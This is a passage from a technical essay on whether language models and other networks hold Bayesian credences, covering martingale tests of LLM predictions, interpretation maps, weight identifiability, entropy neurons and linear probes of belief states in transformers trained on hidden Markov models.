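Even predictions about whole sequences can fail to distinguish two priors if the sequences are short. A prior that gives half its weight to a bias of 0.211 and half to a bias of 0.789 assigns the same probability as the uniform prior to every sequence of up to three tosses. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.778 under the first prior and 0.8 under the uniform prior. After thirty heads, the probabilities are 0.789 and 0.969. An experimenter can collect only finitely many predictions, so in practice this method yields either an estimate of a credal state or an exact answer that depends on an assumption about the prior's shape.

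Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, estimated the prior implied by the predictions of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on sequences of tosses from simulated coins, whose biases they drew from a prior they chose. They then had the trained network generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tosses with no prompt, and recorded the frequency of heads in each. The distribution of those frequencies estimates the implied prior. To validate the method, they compared this estimate with the prior they had used to draw the biases. Running a Pólya urn many times and recording the proportion of red balls each run settles on would recover the uniform prior in the same way.

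The theorem also requires exchangeability, which Costa notes often fails where timing or causes matter. It plainly fails for ordinary text, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are not equally common. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes it only for examples within one task, and treats it as a property of the process that generates them, not of the network. A set of examples may therefore be exchangeable when the network's predictions about them are not, and it is the predictions that have to be exchangeable if the theorem is to yield a credal state for the network. (Where order does matter, different hidden processes can generate the same observable sequences, so even complete predictions may fit several descriptions of a system's beliefs.)

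### Martingale tests of language models

Researchers usually test for exchangeability through one of its consequences, the *martingale property*. Let $p_n$ be the probability a system gives to heads on the next toss after it has seen $n$ tosses. The property is that

$$E[\,p_{n+k} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n\,] = p_n$$

for every $k$, where the average on the left is over the system's own predictions of the tosses in between. A system that satisfies it can't expect its probability to drift in a particular direction. The urn with four red balls and two black passes. The next draw changes the probability of red from 4/6 to 5/7 if it is red, which has probability 4/6, and to 4/7 if it is black, which has probability 2/6. The average is 4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 4/6.

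Failing the test rules out exchangeability, but a process can pass without being exchangeable. Consider an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, where each drawn ball is returned along with extra balls of the same colour, one after the first draw and ten after the second. This urn has the martingale property, but the order of the draws matters. Drawing red then black leaves two red balls out of thirteen, while drawing black then red leaves eleven.

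Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed each model 50 coin tosses and had it generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian with a uniform prior over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 tosses. When they used numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

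The long runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Falck and colleagues point out that small chances of error add up when a model generates a long sequence. A model could therefore be nearly Bayesian at every step and still fail. For example, a model with a 1 per cent chance of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step will depart at least once in 25 steps with probability 0.22, and in 100 steps with probability 0.63.

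Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors, because their predictions change when the examples are reordered. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, they measured how much worse the models' predictions are than a Bayesian's. After 256 coin tosses, the prediction error of Qwen2.5-7B, measured as log loss, was only 0.020 bits per toss higher than a Bayesian's, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-14B was only 0.011 bits higher. For comparison, predicting a fair coin gives a log loss of one bit per toss. The researchers calculated these figures after mixing each model's probabilities with a 1 per cent share of a uniform guess. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few examples.

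An error that barely affects prediction can still be large for someone trying to read a credence. If the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.5, a model that assigns 0.58 adds only 0.020 bits to its expected loss. Long prompts also make the prior harder to infer. After one head, a prior equivalent to an urn with one ball of each colour gives heads a probability of 0.67, while one equivalent to an urn with five of each gives 0.55. After 192 heads in 256 tosses, they give 0.748 and 0.741, and mistaking one for the other would add about 0.0002 bits to the expected loss. Qwen's errors are many times larger than that, so good predictions after 256 tosses are no evidence about which of the two priors it started with.

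The property also applies to a model's opinions about ordinary questions. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o scored how confident the text sounded at each stage. The researchers fitted a straight line to predict the change in confidence from the confidence before it. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so confidence tended to move further in the direction it already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 per step for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum questions. With a slope of 0.1, an answer that begins at 0.8 moves up by 0.06 more per step, on average, than one that begins at 0.2.

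He and colleagues say they use "belief" loosely, for what a model expresses in its output. The slope could therefore be positive even if the underlying credence never moves. If models open with hedges and end with firm conclusions, a judge will score the opening nearer to 0.5 than the ending. He and colleagues checked whether the judges agreed, but agreement would not rule out this explanation, because every judge reads the same hedges.

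In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions so that they could compute the probability of each option directly, without a judge. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift, as did further training that penalised it. Kim and colleagues stress that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

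They also suggest that the model has a coherent "true belief" that it reaches only after the drift. Their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On a test of common-sense questions, the settled probabilities pointed to the right option 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent both when they asked the model once in the usual way and when they used the five sampled answers at the start. The repeated answers may have pushed the model into a different state instead of revealing the one it was in.

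Coherence may improve with scale. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found evidence that the larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. The models in all of these tests date from 2025 or earlier and many are small, so the strongest models of 2026 may not make errors of the same size. Smaller errors would make an estimate of a model's implied prior more trustworthy, but the prior would still be inferred from predictions.

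### Interpretation maps

One can also look at how a system's internal state changes, rather than collecting its predictions, and ask whether the changes amount to Bayesian learning. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) makes this question precise.

A *machine*, in their sense, is a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule for how each input changes the state, possibly with an element of chance. An interpretation map for the machine comes with a model that gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis. The map is consistent if interpreting the updated state gives the same result as applying Bayes's theorem to the interpretation of the old state:

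$$\psi(h|y') = \frac{\psi(h|y)\,\phi(s|h)}{\sum_{g}\psi(g|y)\,\phi(s|g)}$$

Here $y$ is the old state, $s$ the input and $y'$ the new state. $\psi(h|y)$ is the credence in hypothesis $h$ that the map assigns to state $y$, and $\phi(s|h)$ is the likelihood. The sum runs over all hypotheses $g$.

One of their examples is a counter with two tallies that both start at 1. It adds 1 to the first tally for each head and 1 to the second for each tail. The counter keeps the same numbers as the urn but makes no draws or predictions.

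It has at least two substantial interpretations. On one, the coin could have any bias, and the starting state is a uniform prior, so the state (4, 2) means what four red balls and two black meant for the urn. On the other, the coin is one of two kinds, landing heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time. Writing $k$ for the first tally minus the second, the credence in the heads-heavy coin is $3^k/(1+3^k)$. At (3, 2) that is 0.75. If another head comes up, Bayes's theorem raises it to

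$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.9$$

and the formula gives 9/10 for the new state (4, 2), as consistency requires.

Every machine also has trivial interpretations. Suppose the hypotheses are rain and no rain tomorrow, the tosses have no bearing on the weather, and the map assigns credence 0.7 in rain to every state of the counter. The credence then stays at 0.7 after every toss, as Bayes's theorem requires, so the map passes.

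| Interpretation | State (3, 2) | State (4, 2), after another head | Probability of heads next at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin of any bias | average bias 0.60 | average bias 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One of two coins | credence 0.75 in the heads-heavy coin | credence 0.90 in the heads-heavy coin | 0.70 |
| Rain tomorrow | credence 0.7 in rain | credence 0.7 in rain | the same in every state |

*Every* prior over the coin's bias gives the counter a consistent interpretation. Under a given prior, the state $(i, j)$ represents the distribution obtained by multiplying that prior by $\theta^{i-1}(1-\theta)^{j-1}$ and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The tallies contain all the information about the tosses needed to update any of these priors, so the way the machine works doesn't restrict which prior it has.

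A machine that simply records its inputs allows even more interpretations to count as consistent. Any Bayesian model of those inputs, about any subject, gives a consistent map that computes the posterior from the recording. All the inference then happens in the map. This matters for language models because they have the whole text so far available as they compute each new token. An interpretation map that takes in everything the model retains could pass the consistency test because someone built a good Bayesian reasoner into the map.

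Consistency rules out some interpretations when a machine discards information. Virgo and colleagues describe a second counter that keeps only the difference between heads and tails. It supports the two-coin interpretation but not the uniform prior, because it is in the same state after two heads as after three heads and a tail. A forecaster with a uniform prior would give the next head a probability of 3/4 in the first case and 4/6 in the second. They also show that a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if it can move from any state to any other on any input.

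On the other hand, the condition places no constraint on what happens after an input to which the map gives probability zero. One can therefore interpret a machine as certain of something, and nothing it does after that certainty proves wrong will count against the interpretation. The condition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which a trained network will rarely achieve. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating, but any condition loose enough to admit a system with errors like Qwen's would also admit more maps.

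De Finetti's theorem narrows the choice of interpretation if the machine makes predictions. Suppose the first counter displays its first tally divided by the total, and we treat the display as its probability of heads. At (4, 2) it displays 0.67, which fits the uniform prior and rules out the two-coin interpretation. The display cannot rule out that the machine also has a credence of 0.7 in rain, since that credence would not affect its predictions about the coin. It also cannot show that the tallies count heads rather than red balls. The decision to treat the display as a probability also comes from outside the machine.

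### Two readings of the same spikes

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they ask whether neurons encode probabilities parametrically or by sampling. *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors include proponents of rival theories, reports that Shivkumar and colleagues (2018) and Lange and colleagues (2023) found close relationships between models that researchers used to regard as mutually exclusive.

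A made-up case shows how both kinds of code could describe the same activity. Two neurons respond to a striped picture, and in a short interval the first fires eight times and the second twice. Each spike might be a random draw about the tilt of one small edge in the picture, left if it comes from the first neuron and right if it comes from the second. The activity then encodes a credence of about 0.8 that the edge tilts left. Each spike might instead be evidence about the orientation of the whole pattern, favouring 10 degrees to the left if it comes from the first neuron and 10 degrees to the right if it comes from the second. In that case, the activity encodes a bell curve centred 6 degrees to the left.

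These readings are compatible because they concern different variables. If both neurons fire twice as often, the credence about the small edge stays at 0.8, with more draws behind it, while the bell curve becomes narrower. Whether these neurons sample or store parameters therefore depends on which variable the probabilities are about. Haefner and colleagues say a testable theory has to specify that variable, the model of how observations arise, the aspects of neural activity that carry the information, and the aspects of the posterior that this activity captures.

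### What could choose between interpretations

One proposed rule is to prefer the interpretation that matches the world. Virgo and colleagues mention it as a possible motive behind the free energy principle, a theory on which a system's internal states come to encode beliefs about its surroundings. Under this rule, a counter that receives tosses from a coin of one of the two kinds would have the two-coin prior. But believers can be wrong, like the person in Rescorla's example who thinks a biased coin is fair, and the rule would attribute more accurate credences to that person than they actually have. Virgo and colleagues make consistency depend only on the machine to allow for such mistakes.

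Considering a system's history avoids some of this difficulty. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a designer's intention, or selection by evolution, might favour one interpretation over another. For a trained network, the equivalent is its training. Baker and colleagues drew coins from a known prior and rewarded a network for predicting them, which gave them a reason to interpret its states in terms of that prior. But a network may not learn what it is trained to learn, so they still had to compare its output with that prior. Nobody has a comparable record of the prior behind the text used to train a large language model.

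Haefner and colleagues hold that neural activity represents a probability distribution only if there is a mapping from one to the other, later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping, and the system uses the representation in some way. They note that the retina contains probabilistic information, since an outsider can always apply Bayes's theorem to its activity, but they do not count this as a representation in the brain. These requirements also rule out the machine that only records its inputs, and they weigh against the counter's supposed credence in rain, which makes no difference to anything the counter does.

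They also list ease of decoding as a feature of a good neural representation, meaning that later circuits should be able to extract the information with limited time and computing power. This criterion, applied to a network, would favour an interpretation map no more complicated than what the rest of the network could compute from the same activations. It would exclude maps that do the inference themselves, but it would allow both substantial interpretations of the counter, since each needs only a short calculation from the two tallies.

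How the counter is used can distinguish those two priors. Suppose it is connected to a device that buys or refuses bets, and the device is offered a ticket that costs 68 pence and pays £1 if the next toss is heads. At (4, 2), the ticket is worth about 67 pence under the uniform prior and 70 pence under the two-coin prior, so a machine that values only money would refuse it under the uniform prior and buy it under the two-coin prior. Buying the ticket is evidence for the two-coin prior only if we assume the machine values only money, because a machine with the uniform prior and a different utility could also buy it.

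## What has been read directly from network weights

Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce exactly the same behavior, so an individual weight has no fixed role, unlike the counter's two tallies.

### Different weights, same function

Most networks contain layers of *hidden units*, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its input weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the answer on through its output weights. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping two units in a layer, along with their input and output weights, changes the stored numbers but not the network's function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which give the same function.

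Some units also allow rescaling. A *rectified* unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. If its input weight is 3 and its output weight is 0.4, an input of 2 contributes 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the next layer. Doubling the input weight to 6 and halving the output weight to 0.2 leaves the contribution at 2.4. The same works for any positive factor, so a whole curve of settings computes the same function. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), gives this kind of redundancy as the usual reason why classical statistics, which assumes a single best setting, fails for realistic networks.

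If a network has a credence of 0.7 in rain, doubling one weight and halving another in this way should not change that credence, because the network does the same calculation with one intermediate quantity in different units. So no credence can depend on the value of an individual weight alone. It could depend on a combination of weights that rescaling preserves, such as the product 3 × 0.4, or on how the network calculates its outputs, since two networks might produce the same outputs by quite different calculations.

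Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues about networks that work with a finite group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the hours on a clock under addition. If shifting the input around the group does not change the network's function, and the weights meet some further conditions, an observer can recover the group's entire combination table from the weights. In the clock example, someone with only the weights could discover that 9 and 5 make 2, but, as with the two networks trained on speeds and sizes, they could not tell that the numbers stood for hours.

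### What predictions fix instead

Roeder and colleagues asked what two networks must have in common if they make the same predictions. They divide a language model into two parts. The first part turns the text so far, $x$, into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called its *representation*. The second part stores a list $g(y)$ of the same length for every token $y$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's logit, so

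$$P(y|x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Suppose two models of this form give every token the same probability after every text. Then they also agree on the ratio between the probabilities of, say, "rain" and "snow". The denominator cancels out of that ratio, and taking logarithms leaves a linear equation that relates one model's representation to the other's. Each further pair of tokens supplies another equation. Once there are as many independent equations as entries in the representation, they have a unique solution:

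$$f'(x) = A\,f(x)$$

where $A$ is a single invertible matrix that works for every text. One model's representations are therefore a rotated, stretched or sheared copy of the other's.

The individual entries remain arbitrary. For example, if $f(x)$ is (2, 1) and the list for "rain" is (1, 3), the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Doubling the first entry of every representation and halving the first entry of every token's list gives 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 3, which is still 5. The theorem is also about activations and does not recover the weights that produced them.

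Real models never agree exactly on next-token probabilities, and approximate agreement guarantees much less about their representations. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Nielsen and colleagues that two models can have next-token probabilities that are very similar by the usual measure without having similar representations.

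Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. They consider networks trained to the optimum on unlimited data, so that every run ends with the same outputs. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, the earlier representations from two runs match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$. This square root is already 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01 and 0.46 when $L$ is 0.1, and $L$ is hard to measure in practice. Independent components analysis, a standard technique, can then remove most of the remaining freedom to rotate, leaving only the order and signs of the entries undetermined.

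*Statistical identifiability* means that separate training runs agree on a representation. *Structural identifiability* is the stronger property that the representation matches some hidden factor in the process that generated the data, and proving it takes further assumptions about that process. For example, two training runs might agree on a direction that tracks mentions of umbrellas when a researcher had hoped it tracked rain.

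### A classifier with no identifiable prior

Even weights that are completely fixed by a network's outputs can leave its prior open. Consider a classifier that takes one number $x$, the overnight fall in air pressure on some scale, and returns the probability of rain. It has no hidden units to swap or rescale, only a slope $w$ and an intercept $b$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wet}|x)}{P(\text{dry}|x)} = wx + b$$

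Suppose that readings on wet days follow a bell curve with mean $m_1$, readings on dry days follow one with mean $m_0$, both curves have variance 1, and a proportion $p$ of days are wet. Bayes's theorem then gives the ideal weights:

$$w = m_1 - m_0, \qquad b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{m_1^2 - m_0^2}{2}$$

In three towns with different climates, the ideal classifier has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0:

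| Town | Prior for rain | Mean on wet days | Mean on dry days | Posterior at a reading of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 | −1 | 0.731 |
| B | 0.731 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.731 |
| C | 0.881 | 2 | 0 | 0.731 |

A reading of 0.5 is evidence for rain in town A, where it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731. It is evidence against rain in town C, where it lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.731, and in town B it leaves the probability at 0.731. Yet the three classifiers have the same weights. The weights determine the posterior for every reading, but they do not separate the prior from the likelihood, because any prior between 0 and 1 fits them given a suitable pair of means.

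Weather records from the town would show which prior an ideal forecaster there should have, but not that the classifier has that prior, since it never calculates with $p$.

The intercept can start out as a prior and stop being one during training. Engineers sometimes set a classifier's final bias from the class frequencies before training. In town C, that would make the intercept ln(0.881/0.119) = 2, and with a slope of 0 the classifier would predict rain with probability 0.881 whatever the reading. Training would then raise the slope to 2 and lower the intercept to 0.

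### Word frequencies in the output layer

Language models have a comparable bias. In OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), the last block adds the same list of numbers to every representation just before the model computes the logits. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 passages and compared them with word frequencies in its training text. For the smallest GPT-2, the KL divergence between the two, which is 0 when distributions match, was 0.14. Removing the bias raised it to 0.83, because probability shifted from common words to rare ones.

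The pattern is visible in the weights. Multiplying the bias by each word's stored list of numbers gives a score, and these scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation with word frequencies in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

Some information about a model's probabilities has therefore been read from its weights, but the same information may be stored elsewhere in another model. Removing the bias from the largest GPT-2 raised the divergence only from 0.14 to 0.17, so other parts of that model must keep its predictions close to the word frequencies. In the smaller version of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, removing a short bias from an earlier step raised the divergence from 0.20 to 0.39. Removing the final bias, which is much longer because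 it has a separate entry for every token, raised it only to 0.23, although that bias would be the obvious place to store frequencies.

The match with word frequencies is by itself weak evidence of a stored prior, because the posteriors of any accurate predictor average out to the overall frequencies, however it computes them. For example, the classifier in town C gives rain an average probability of 0.881 over the year, although its intercept is 0.

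### Neurons that change confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) investigated why a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer have large output weights but hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

These neurons work indirectly. The matrix that converts representations into logits gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 directions in the smallest GPT-2's representations, and the neurons write almost entirely to those directions. (Predictions therefore barely constrain that part of the representation, which weakens the theorem of Roeder and colleagues in practice.) Before computing the logits, the model divides the representation by a measure of its size, a step called LayerNorm. Activity in the low-weight directions makes the representation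 larger, so the division shrinks its other components and therefore the logits. Like raising the temperature, this evens out the probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

Stolfo and colleagues call these *entropy neurons*, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. They gave GPT-2 passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict with great confidence. When they kept one neuron from rising above its first-pass average during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions there fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which makes predictions slightly worse when the top-ranked token is right but avoids a large error when it is wrong.

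They also found *token frequency neurons*, which move predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. One of these, in Pythia 410M, moves predictions towards the frequencies when it becomes more active, even though its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones. This is because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies. Someone who looked only at the neuron's output weights would have expected the opposite effect.

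Later work shows how much an entropy neuron's role depends on the rest of the network. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) took GPT-2 models, replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant, and briefly retrained the models to adapt. In the medium-sized model, the same three neurons still had the weights that identify entropy neurons. Fixing each of them at its average activation made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the altered model's. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, down from 2.86, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons' effect was not the only cause.

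Entropy neurons do not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the two kinds of model and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights.

### Splitting weights into components

Researchers have recently turned from single neurons to weight components that may span many neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into sums of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations and writes one pattern to the output. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. They favour splits in which few pieces matter at a time, and test them by removing the pieces judged irrelevant, wholly or partly, in the combinations that do the most damage.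 About 10,000 pieces were in use, and about 205 of them mattered at a typical position in the text.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced part of this probability to pieces of the model that carry information about femaleness from "princess" to the next position. Removing one of these pieces from the full model made "his" the top prediction. After "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, but the corresponding pieces are less gender-specific, responding in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main pieces from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

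A default that gives way to evidence is more like a prior than a word frequency is. But the account is far from complete. For the princess sentence, six pieces are enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than in the full model. When the researchers restored other pieces in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. An account with 150 pieces held up much better, at 0.443, but they did not try to explain what all 150 do.

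Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons such as ":)" with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, which is good evidence that the piece helps produce emoticons. They acknowledge that they picked an easy case, and conventional retraining on 947 examples gave better results.

A matrix can be split in many ways into pieces that add up to it. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone do not show which split corresponds to mechanisms the model uses. Their method ties each piece to a pattern in the activations that it reads or writes. They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. For each piece, a language model was given four passages that activated that piece and one that activated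 a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their pieces and 20 per cent, no better than chance, with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Both methods find their pieces by running text through the network, so neither relies on the weights alone.

### Words and what they describe

All of these findings concern the probabilities of tokens, not credences about what the tokens describe. If "her" has a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost", the other 0.414 does not measure doubt about whether the princess is female, because much of it could belong to continuations such as "the battle" or "everything". Comparing "her" only with "his" would exclude those continuations but still not measure that doubt, because the princess may have lost a letter that belonged to the prince.

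Confidence about wording can also differ from confidence about the world. A model that is certain a room contains a sofa might still divide its probability equally between "sofa" and "couch", which gives one bit of entropy, as much as a fair coin toss. An entropy neuron that flattened or sharpened the model's predictions would change the probabilities of both words without necessarily changing any credence about the room.

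Token probabilities are better candidates for credences about the text itself. After reading an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the 67-million-parameter model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces of the weights cut this to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. Without those pieces, the model still favoured closing the bracket but no longer singled out the right kind. If the model has a credence here, it is about which symbol comes next, and the token probability applies to that same hypothesis.

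## Experiments on sequence models whose correct beliefs are known

Researchers have looked for credences about the hidden causes of text by training networks on sequences from processes they designed. Each process has hidden states that influence which symbols appear. Because the researchers know how the process works, they can calculate the probability an ideal reasoner would give each hidden state at every step. They can then check whether the network's activations contain these probabilities.

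### Hidden states and belief updates

A *hidden Markov model* is a process that moves at random among a set of states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Suppose, for example, the weather alternates between unsettled and settled spells. Rain falls on 80 per cent of days in an unsettled spell and 20 per cent of days in a settled one, and each night the spell has a 10 per cent chance of changing. The observer records only whether each day was wet or dry.

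Each symbol has a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits the symbol and moves to state $j$. With the unsettled state first, the matrix for a wet day is

$$T^{(\text{wet})} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is 0.8 × 0.9, the chance that a day in an unsettled spell is wet and the spell then continues.

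The observer's *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden states, here a pair of credences. Suppose it starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the first day is wet. Multiplying the pair by the matrix gives (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.02, 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18) = (0.37, 0.13). These two numbers add up to 0.50, the probability that the day would be wet. Dividing by that total gives (0.74, 0.26), so the observer now has credence 0.74 that tomorrow belongs to an unsettled spell. The general rule is

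$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $b$ is the old belief state, $x$ is the symbol, $b'$ is the new belief state, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, which adds up the entries. The probability of rain tomorrow is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. A second wet day would raise the credence in an unsettled spell to 0.835. It can never pass 0.872, however long the rain lasts, because the spell may always change overnight.

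### Decoding beliefs from activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduced the experiment that later studies build on. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief state in Mess3 consists of three credences, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the point differently, and repeating the three moves in every possible order produces a fractal.

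They ran all possible input sequences through the trained network and recorded 64 activations from its final layer at each position. For every sequence they also calculated the correct belief state. They then fitted a linear regression

$$\hat{b} = Wa + c$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $\hat{b}$ is the estimated belief state. For each hidden state, the regression takes a weighted sum of the 64 activations and adds a constant. It chooses the weights in $W$ and the constants in $c$ to make the squared errors as small as possible. The estimates reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

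A regression with enough inputs can fit many patterns, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, as in the weather example, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol carry the same information. (The probability of rain is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the credence in an unsettled spell.) Decoding could therefore succeed just because the network predicts the next symbol well. To test whether the network represents more than its next prediction, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit helps predict the third but not the second.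 Distances between decoded beliefs closely matched distances between correct beliefs, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that it would need only later, although the researchers had to combine activations from all its layers to find it.

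One transformer with hand-chosen weights predicts this process perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee that a linear probe will succeed, so the success of linear probes on trained networks is a finding about how those networks arrange information.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes's theorem or calculates each belief from scratch using the whole sequence. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate layers of transformers in simple settings contain fractals that differ from those of an optimal predictor but are closely related to them. They connected the transformers' fractals to a constrained form of belief updating.

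### Several hidden processes at once

Text depends on many things at once, and a joint belief about all of them grows quickly with their number. If a belief about each of five processes takes three numbers, a joint belief takes 3⁵ = 243, of which 242 can vary freely because they must sum to 1. If the processes are independent given the symbols so far, an observer can instead keep a separate belief about each, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 free numbers, and multiply them when the joint belief is needed.

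Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which arrangement a transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel, three copies of Mess3 and two of a process called Bloch Walk, and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. Covering 95 per cent of the variation in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The directions in which the activations varied with one process were nearly at right angles to those for the other processes. Networks with enough dimensions to represent the full joint belief used about as few.

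The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs about the five processes, because a token that looks unlikely for one process is more likely to be a random replacement, and so is weaker evidence about the other four. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore no longer gives the best predictions. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and spread into more only later. With 20 per cent of the tokens replaced, the networks stayed close to the ten-dimensional arrangement.

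Networks with either arrangement could make the same predictions, so this result is evidence about internal organisation that predictions alone could not provide. But in all five processes the belief state corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the next output, so this experiment, unlike the one with random bits, cannot show that the networks track anything beyond the next token.

### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

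Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, brought the test closer to natural language. Google's Gemma-2-2B generated the training text while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at every token, along one of eight directions. Each direction corresponds to a feature that some kinds of text normally activate, and Jerpelea chose features that were unrelated to one another. The hidden state is the direction in use. The eight states form a ring, and at each token the state has a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours.

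The text looks ordinary, and each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, enough to move a probability of 50 per cent to between 51 and 53 per cent. Jerpelea trained a network with 110 million parameters from scratch on 400,000 such documents, each 256 tokens long. For comparison, he calculated the posterior of an ideal observer who knows the ring and how each push changes Gemma's token probabilities.

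A linear probe recovered this posterior from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's highest-credence state was the true one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer's.

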